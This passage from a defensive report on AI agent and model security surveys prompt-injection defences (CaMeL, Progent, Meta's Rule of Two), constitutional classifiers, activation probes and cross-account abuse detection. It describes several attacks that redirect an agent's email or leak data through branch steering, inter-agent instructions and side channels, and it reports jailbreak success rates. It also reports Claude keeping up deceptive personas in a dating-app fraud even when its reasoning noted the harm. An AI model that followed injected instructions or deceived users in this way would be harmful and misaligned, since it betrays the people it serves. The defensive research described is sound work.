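address  = reader("What is Bob's address?", notes, type=Email)
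title    = reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_from_drive(title)
send_email(to=address, attach=document)
```

Suppose someone who can edit the notes has replaced Bob's address with their own, and the firm's policy lets the agent email a document only to people who already have permission to read it.

1. The planner writes the program from the recruiter's request alone, so nothing in the notes can add a step.
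2. The interpreter opens the notes and labels them as untrusted.
3. The reader returns the attacker's address. It has the format of an email address, so it passes the format check, and the interpreter labels it untrusted as well.
4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose label lists the recruiter and Bob as permitted readers.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs the policy. The attacker is not a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the recruiter to approve it.

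The 2023 design would have sent the document, because it had no labels to check.

The outcome still depends on the policy. If the attacker instead changes the document's title to that of a salary list Bob may read, the email satisfies the policy and Bob receives the wrong file. If Bob works for a client and doesn't yet have access to the document, the recruiter's genuine request fails the same check as the attack. The recruiter then has to approve it and notice whether the address is right.

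CaMeL's policies also examine one tool call at a time, so they cannot easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring a security agent to resolve or escalate an incident before it finishes. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, maps the paths the program could take and checks them against such rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives that path as feedback and writes a new plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan.

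### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

Narisetty and colleagues report that in DeepMind's tests on AgentDojo, agents under attack completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No injection of the kind CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which probably comes from an earlier version of DeepMind's paper.

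AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the agent learns at checkout that it must log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of these new tasks without a defence. With CaMeL, neither it nor the other three models in the main comparison completed any.

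CaMeL was almost certain to score zero because every task needs something it does not allow, so the result is a poor guide to how it would handle an ordinary mix of work. It does rule out CaMeL for requests such as "do everything on this to-do list". DRIFT, a system that lets a model approve changes to the plan, completed 30% of the same tasks with GPT-4o. Three of AgentDyn's authors also developed DRIFT, and their earlier paper, *DRIFT* (2025), reported a similar pattern in completion rates on AgentDojo's six open-ended tasks: 25.7% without a defence, 17.8% with DRIFT and zero with CaMeL.

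CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on 112 industrial tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team first had to describe the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner must write code to handle results it has not seen.

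### Attacks that CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls actions, so it does not protect the text that people read. A job application could still make the model that reads it write a misleading summary of the candidate, and the recruiter might act on it. DeepMind explicitly excluded such attacks from CaMeL's scope. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user enters, including anything an attacker has tricked the user into pasting.

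Outside text can also influence which part of an existing plan runs. If the program emails invitations to candidates whom the reader rates as suitable and rejections to the rest, an injection that changes a candidate's rating also changes which email they receive. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL permits it because both branches were already in the plan.

Information can also leak through the program's behaviour. If a plan opens an outside web page once for each name on a confidential shortlist, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many names there are, even though the agent never sent the list. An error that occurs only when a certain person is on the list reveals whether that person is there. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system, one of them through errors. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting loops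 that depend on confidential data and having the program handle errors the same way as successes.

The guarantee also fails when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, built a system of three agents and protected each one with CaMeL. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address as well.

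The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put its summary, which still contained the injection, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats every incoming request as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

The team's fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the receiving planner sees only the names of the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. The zero is weaker evidence of security than the system's design, because the test used AgentDojo's attacks and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection.

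### Fewer permissions and sandboxes

A firm can get some protection without redesigning its agent by applying least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its work. An agent that summarises applications doesn't need a tool that sends email, and without one it cannot email the shortlist. A login alone doesn't limit an agent enough. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

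A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network connections an agent can reach. It can stop malicious code from spreading through the firm's computers but, as Tallam and Miller point out, it does not prevent the misuse of actions the agent is allowed to take. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

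### Permissions that change with the task

Fixed permissions have to cover every task an agent might receive, so they are too broad for most individual tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes a new set of rules for each request. A rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. The system blocks any tool call the rules do not allow.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before it reads any outside text. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. For example, if the agent finds a to-do list that includes posting a summary on Slack, it needs permission to post there. A prompt injection could similarly lead the model to propose letting the agent email the attacker.

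Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a tool call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

Any other change needs approval, so even if the model that proposes the rules is fooled, it cannot give the agent more power on its own.

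On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o and largely preserved the agent's ability to do its work. The test automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the result measures how well the model wrote the rules, not the guarantee, which depends on someone refusing bad requests. Without any later changes, the first set of rules reduced the rate to 2.5%.

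Progent does not stop attacks that use only permitted calls. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel, arguing that even a person could not recognise them. Like CaMeL, Progent does not protect text. Firms can add their own fixed rules, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing policies by hand is error-prone and that the guarantee is only as good as the policies.

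Progent also reduced how often agents completed AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. GPT-4o completed 6.7% with Progent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 25%, compared with just over half for each model without it. Li and colleagues found that Progent's rules became less accurate when the agent had many tools, and eventually blocked almost everything useful over a long task.

### An attacker who knows about Progent

Adaptive attacks had already broken most of the filters and training methods that looked strong on fixed tests. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried one against Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to act as the agent and to write the rules. Their injection presented the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the rules. They ran eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments and repeated the test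 three times.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Average task completion under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, but that may reflect the attack's weakness more than Progent's strength. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one template on one weak model, whereas the attackers who broke the filters rewrote their text many times. They did not test an attack that used only calls the rules already allowed, which seems the most promising approach.

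The drawbacks were clearer, as task completion fell by about two-fifths and the protected agent made roughly 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger model would probably write better rules. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle, but they are candid about the limits of their test.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Firms that don't want to write detailed policies can use a simpler test of an agent's design. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

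- it processes untrustworthy input
- it can reach private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

The recruitment agent has all three, since it reads strangers' applications, can search the company mailbox and can send email. Removing any one of them breaks the route from the injected text to the theft, but each option has a price:

| What the firm removes | How the agent then works | What the firm gives up |
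|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from colleagues | Help with applications |
| Private data | It sees one application at a time and has no access to the mailbox | Comparisons between candidates |
| Outside communication | It writes drafts and a recruiter sends them | Automatic replies |

An agent can sometimes change its permissions during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

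The rule addresses only the most serious outcomes. An agent without private data could still send abusive messages in the firm's name, and one that only writes drafts could still mislead the recruiter. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and accepts that some useful agents will need all three properties. It calls for human approval or another reliable check on those agents.

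### Whether people read what they approve

CaMeL, Progent and the Rule of Two can all leave a difficult decision to a person. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, so approval would fail to protect them. The CaMeL paper also warns of user fatigue, and Meta says a design that follows the Rule of Two could still fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning.

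The concern is reasonable, but it rests on arguments rather than measurements. Shi and colleagues simulated approval too. When their simulated user accepted everything, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time. When the user refused any request that added a malicious address or gave unrestricted access to a money-transfer tool, no attack succeeded. A busy recruiter would probably fall somewhere between the two, but the experiment does not show where.

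Asking the user for approval less often should help. Only 6% of Progent's rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval. Tallam and Miller propose letting an agent read harmless data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when it changes the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval before it sends email or moves money. Each request should also include the information the person needs to judge it. The recruiter has a better chance of noticing the altered address if the agent asks "Send this file to an address found in the meeting notes, outside the company?" instead of "Send email?"

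### Nine defences for a secret in a prompt

An experiment from April 2026 appears to give unusually strong support for putting checks in ordinary code. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into a model's system prompt. An attacking model then tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and using the replies to improve its next attempts. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

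The team scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the assistant's name or phrases from the prompt. The table gives the round in which the score first reached at least 0.9:

| Defence | Round of a severe leak |
|---|---:|
| None | 9 |
| Filtering incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
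| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 |
| Output filter alone | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

The output filter is a few lines of code that block any reply containing text from the system prompt. The two configurations that included it leaked nothing in three runs each. Deep and colleagues report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

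The conclusion that every defence relying on the model eventually broke is too strong. With every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10, too low to include even one secret. Ordinary code was not always enough, either. The first defence to fail was the filter on incoming messages, which combined fixed patterns with a model.

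The output filter's perfect record also owes a lot to how the team measured leaks, because both the filter and the scoring looked for exact text. If the model had spelled out a secret one letter at a time or put it into a simple code, both would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Many of them work for Swept AI, a seller of security testing that the paper recommends.

The task was much narrower than protecting an agent. The attacker was the user, the model had no tools, each attack was a single message, and the defender knew exactly which strings to look for. When the recruitment agent writes an email, no fixed string distinguishes a stolen shortlist from a legitimate one, so the software has to check the recipient. Secrets like those in the experiment can be protected more simply, as Deep and colleagues also recommend, by keeping them out of the prompt and having a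 separate service use them when the model calls a tool.

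## Screening individual exchanges for prohibited requests

Providers of hosted models screen each exchange, meaning a request and the model's answer, because some users are attackers seeking dangerous information, such as how to make a nerve agent. Restricting an AI agent's tools protects the user from someone else's instructions, but it does much less when the user is the attacker and the answer itself is dangerous.

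### One request through a hosted service

Suppose the recruitment firm's IT manager asks a hosted model to find out whether the firm's applicant website would let one candidate open another's files. A provider that uses every layer of screening handles the request like this:

1. An input classifier scores the request, and the server blocks it if the score is above a threshold.
2. The model starts to answer, or declines because of its refusal training.
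3. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it. If the score passes the threshold, the server stops the answer partway through.
4. If a quick check finds the exchange suspicious, the server can pass it to a slower, more accurate classifier before deciding.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software that can either pause the model before the next token until a check finishes or run the check while the model keeps generating. The second option adds no delay but may flag text the user has already read. An operator who pauses the model must also decide what happens when a check takes too long. Letting the answer continue may release harmful text, while stopping it interrupts honest users whenever the server is slow.

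Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer contributes. They took a random tenth of the queries that testers had used to seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and ran them against different levels of protection:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
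| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is probably low because testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Even so, refusal training made little difference. It can also fail almost completely. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time.

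A good classifier can hide a weakness in the model behind it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused the requests in one misuse test when its biological classifiers were switched off. Versions with the full safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test even with the classifiers off.

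### Making a constitutional classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are named after the constitution that defines them, a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and prohibit helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues turned such rules into classifiers as follows:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every permitted and prohibited category, along with answers to them.
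2. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known types of jailbreak. A language model also invents new attacks.
3. The team fine-tunes a language model on the results, together with a large collection of harmless conversations.
4. The team chooses the thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives on ordinary conversations below set limits.

The permitted categories are meant to keep the classifier from flagging everything about chemistry. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

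The output classifier has to judge an answer before the model has finished writing it. During training, every token therefore gets the label of the complete answer, and the classifier learns to predict from the opening words whether the full answer will be harmful.

### The results from January 2025

Sharma and colleagues reported results for two versions, one of them a prototype that they invited 405 people to attack. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of the prohibited questions on a subject. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success resulted from a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

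The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. The second version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was practical. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary traffic, or about 19 more of the 5,000 conversations tested, and increased the compute needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

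Human testers attacked the version that refused too much, while the usable version faced only automated attacks, so the results don't show that either system was both practical and robust against people. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a bug bounty programme for the first generation produced one universal jailbreak.

### Judging the question and the answer together

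In the 2025 design, one classifier read the request and another read the answer. Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the question, and testers used this to get past both classifiers. These jailbreaks also made the model less capable, with two of them reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores each new part of the answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more computation. To save most of that computation, they first screen every exchange with a check that uses less of it. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the check only passes exchanges on to the classifier and never blocks them itself.

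The cheapest check of this kind is an activation probe. As a model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are set during training, and σ converts the total into a probability p that the exchange is harmful. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Cunningham and colleagues also average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer.

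In December 2025, Anthropic ran the finished system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and a weighted average of their scores decided the result. The table compares the finished system with earlier designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

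| Design | Computation, relative to the first | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures come from classifiers with different rules, tested on different traffic. Within the table, the drop is only about a third, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. More impressively, the computation added by the classifiers fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%.

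The jailbreak results are encouraging but are based on very few cases. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three to four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

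Google also uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the probe's result in clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, fewer than one in ten, to a language model. The combination appeared to make fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Existing probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones, so the team redesigned them.

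Anthropic argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal values than its output. Kramár and colleagues are less optimistic because their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### What independent testers found

Protection varies widely between companies. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports July estimates of what a low-effort attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every field tested, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro the cost was less than $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that a low-effort attacker would have to spend over $14,000 to find one. FAR.AI warns that a skilled attacker would probably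 do better and that it did not test every kind of attack.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had more success than FAR.AI against GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported, according to the security vendor Penligent, that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI addressed the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. The two results can both be right because FAR.AI tested later and used an automated toolkit. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

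The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes progress. UK AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that attacks seeking biological help took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Providers have concentrated on the most serious harms. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not flag a deceptive payroll email.

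More recent models still fail some of the time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports these success rates for a single attempt in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

As with prompt injection, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chances.

### A probe for cyber misuse

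Requests for help with a cyberattack are especially hard to screen because they resemble both defensive security work and ordinary programming. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes a probe that Alfano, Stein and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI to detect these requests.

Their probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each token's score also depends on earlier messages. They trained it on records of agents at work, which they divided into chunks containing one request, action or explanation each. A language model labelled 1,041,072 training chunks by working through a series of questions about the company's policy. Because each chunk has its own label, the probe can learn to distinguish a harmful request from the model's harmless refusal of it.

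The team compared the probe with text monitors, which are language models that read the conversation. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless traces in a validation set would be flagged. The table shows how the probe and one text monitor, Kimi K3, then performed on new data:

| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful chunks caught in agent traces | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful single requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
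| Harmless single requests about security flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The 20-point lead in the first row probably overstates the probe's advantage. The same process labelled the training and test data, so the probe trained on over a million examples of how that process applied the policy. Kimi K3 had only written instructions and one try at each chunk. The test also left out chunks that the labelling model could not settle, which probably include many of the hardest cases.

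Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had recorded against the unprotected model. With the probe, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. Although the attacker could not adapt to the probe, at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe on its own GPU reduced the model's output by 0.6%. This setup used five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared the original four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

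### Why 5% may be too many

On the main test set, the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless traces. If a provider handled a million similar harmless traces a day and stopped every one the probe flagged, it would interrupt about 54,000 legitimate tasks. A security engineer who ran 20 such tasks a week would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one interruption that week, assuming the errors were independent. Because real abuse is rare, most flags could be wrong.

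These traces were deliberately challenging. The 0.56% rate for ordinary coding is much lower, but it still amounts to 5,600 sessions in a million. A stricter threshold, set to flag at most 1% of the harmless validation traces, reduced the ordinary coding rate to 0.09%, but it also reduced the share of harmful single requests the probe caught from 78.7% to 67.6%.

A provider can keep the looser threshold if a flag only triggers a second check, as in Anthropic's and Google's systems. The extra flags then require more computation instead of interrupting more users.

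### When a defender and an attacker ask the same question

No threshold can separate a harmful request from a harmless one if their wording is identical. The IT manager asks whether the applicant website exposes candidates' files so that the firm can fix the problem, but a thief could ask the same question about the same website.

A provider could refuse both, but a high refusal rate is not a good measure of safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) notes that a model that refused everything would get the highest score. The company's new index therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it is a poor guide to dual-use requests, which could serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

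Refusals can fall heavily on one profession even if they are rare overall. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 biology prompts written by specialists. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Some of the roughly 43% it still didn't answer were close to the boundary of what is safe. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic can hide this pattern because most users never ask specialist biology questions.

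*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) argued that classifiers alone cannot solve the problem of misuse in advanced biology. Anthropic's biological classifier is meant to stop novices from making known weapons, and it blocked a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. But two researchers who used Claude to design or modify toxins met little resistance, because the classifier was not meant to block such work, which could lead to medicines or poisons.

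A request for help with research that could lead to either a treatment or a weapon may not show what the researcher intends. A capable attacker will present the work as medicine, and the researchers may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme in which most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A classifier that blocked all such work would obstruct new treatments, but allowing it could help someone make a weapon.

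This argument is convincing, although Anthropic chose the cases itself and does not claim that the researchers intended harm. The classifiers also had some effect. One researcher working on bird flu could use only Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. But the platform behind the blocked grant application began sending other companies' models prompts that Claude would refuse.

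Anthropic concludes that providers should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users and keep enough data to recognise misuse. Records of earlier exchanges could also help providers detect users who split a prohibited task into harmless-looking requests, since a classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot connect them.

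## Finding abuse across many conversations and accounts

In April 2026, an app studio in China was running more than 20 dating apps in which about three out of four profiles were personas played by Claude. The apps advertised their service as fully human. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them and about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Users paid to keep chatting. The studio also recruited real people to do what Claude couldn't, such as live video calls, which made the service more believable.

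A classifier run on a single one of these conversations would have had little to flag. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, the model's reasoning mentioned the harm, for example after a user had disclosed a serious illness, but the reply still stayed in character.

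The fraud becomes obvious only when someone compares thousands of conversations and finds the same operator behind them. To do that, the provider has to store conversations and analyse them together, usually after the model has responded.

### From stored exchanges to an investigator

Providers' systems differ, but the work generally goes through these stages:

1. The provider stores each request and answer, along with the account, the time, the network address and the payment details.
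2. Classifiers score every exchange.
3. Software adds up the scores for each account.
4. A language model summarises the exchanges, and software groups similar ones.
5. Other software looks for accounts that share a payment card, a network or a pattern of activity.
6. Investigators read the cases that stand out and decide what to do.

The scoring has to use little computation per conversation because it covers everything, so it can use the same sequence of small and large models as live screening. The choice of model also affects which errors occur. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some language models consistently labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained heavily for safety labelled too much.

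Adding up scores across an account's exchanges can make a weak classifier useful. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of harmless exchanges and only 10% of exchanges involving one kind of fraud, and every account has 200 exchanges. Honest accounts average two flags and fraudulent ones average 20. If investigators look only at accounts with ten or more flags, they will see over 99% of the fraudulent accounts and about one in 25,000 honest accounts.

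This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent, but they often aren't. The classifier may repeatedly flag a crime novelist or a security engineer for the same harmless reason. Flag totals probably wouldn't have exposed the dating apps either, since so few of their exchanges looked suspicious.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes an Anthropic system that summarises each exchange and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see what a user has been doing overall. It also combines the flags into a violation rate for each user. Reading flagged conversations together can reveal abuse or show that the flags were mistaken. Anthropic found that its classifier for nuclear weapons questions had wrongly flagged some discussions of current events, and that this kind of summary correctly identified them as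 harmless.

### Grouping conversations by subject

Classifiers detect kinds of abuse that somebody has already thought of. To find other kinds, a provider can group conversations and look for groups that seem odd. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early system of this kind at Anthropic.

Clio first has a language model describe each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done. Another model converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A standard method called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters. It assigns each embedding to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the middle of its cluster, and repeats. A language model then reads samples from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories for an analyst to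 browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, far less than paying people to read them would. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that they were working together to produce spam and removed the accounts. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of the schemes would have got past simple text matching, because the wording varied while the meaning stayed the same.

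Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the team looked for clusters where this rating disagreed with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these contain a lot of personal information. The recruitment firm's ordinary work could therefore have looked like an attempt to track people.

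When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards small clusters and any whose summary contains private information. For safety investigations, it drops both protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Even the protected summaries may leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone could extract it.

Tamkin and colleagues did not automatically ban users for appearing in a cluster, since the cluster might include innocent users. Clio also needs many similar conversations to form a pattern, so it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, such as one user asking once about a nerve agent. Providers still have to rely on classifiers for those cases.

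### Connecting accounts to one operator

The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people are involved. The dating-app studio used many throwaway accounts, while another account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated the reseller's account as one person would have mixed up those customers' activities.

Providers therefore look for connections between accounts that don't depend on what anyone typed, such as shared payment cards, email addresses or login networks. The reseller's operators had logged in through the same proxies (servers that hide a user's real location) as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Timing can also connect accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of accounts in a distillation campaign, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

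None of these connections is proof. Many honest people use the same commercial proxies as criminals, and people in one office share a network address. Even a correct link may be weak evidence of what an account was for. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

The provider may have no other evidence if it hasn't kept the conversations. Some business customers have agreements that their conversations won't be stored, and one platform in Anthropic's report hid what its users were asking by using a service with this kind of agreement.

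A person then has to interpret the evidence. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators review the activity to learn what the user was doing and how, try to identify who was responsible, ban the accounts, and use what they learned to improve the classifiers. Leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, and from outside partners and public sources.

### One abusive conversation in ten thousand

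The number of false alarms largely determines whether investigators can do this work at all. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1,000 are abusive, and its classifier has a recall of 90%:

| False-positive rate | Abusive conversations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 900 | about 10,000 | 8% |
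| 0.01% | 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

At five minutes per flag, reviewing the flags in the first row would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for four people. Reviewing those in the last row would take about 160 hours. Improving recall from 90% to 100% would find only 100 more abusive conversations, so once recall is this high, a provider gains more by reducing false alarms.

A second model can reduce false alarms by checking what the first one flags. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases, a 1% false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both flag CVs as attempts to track people, the second model won't clear those false alarms.

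In this calculation, account totals and clusters let investigators judge a few hundred accounts or groups instead of 100,000 separate conversations, most of which would turn out to be harmless.

### Harmful tasks split into harmless requests

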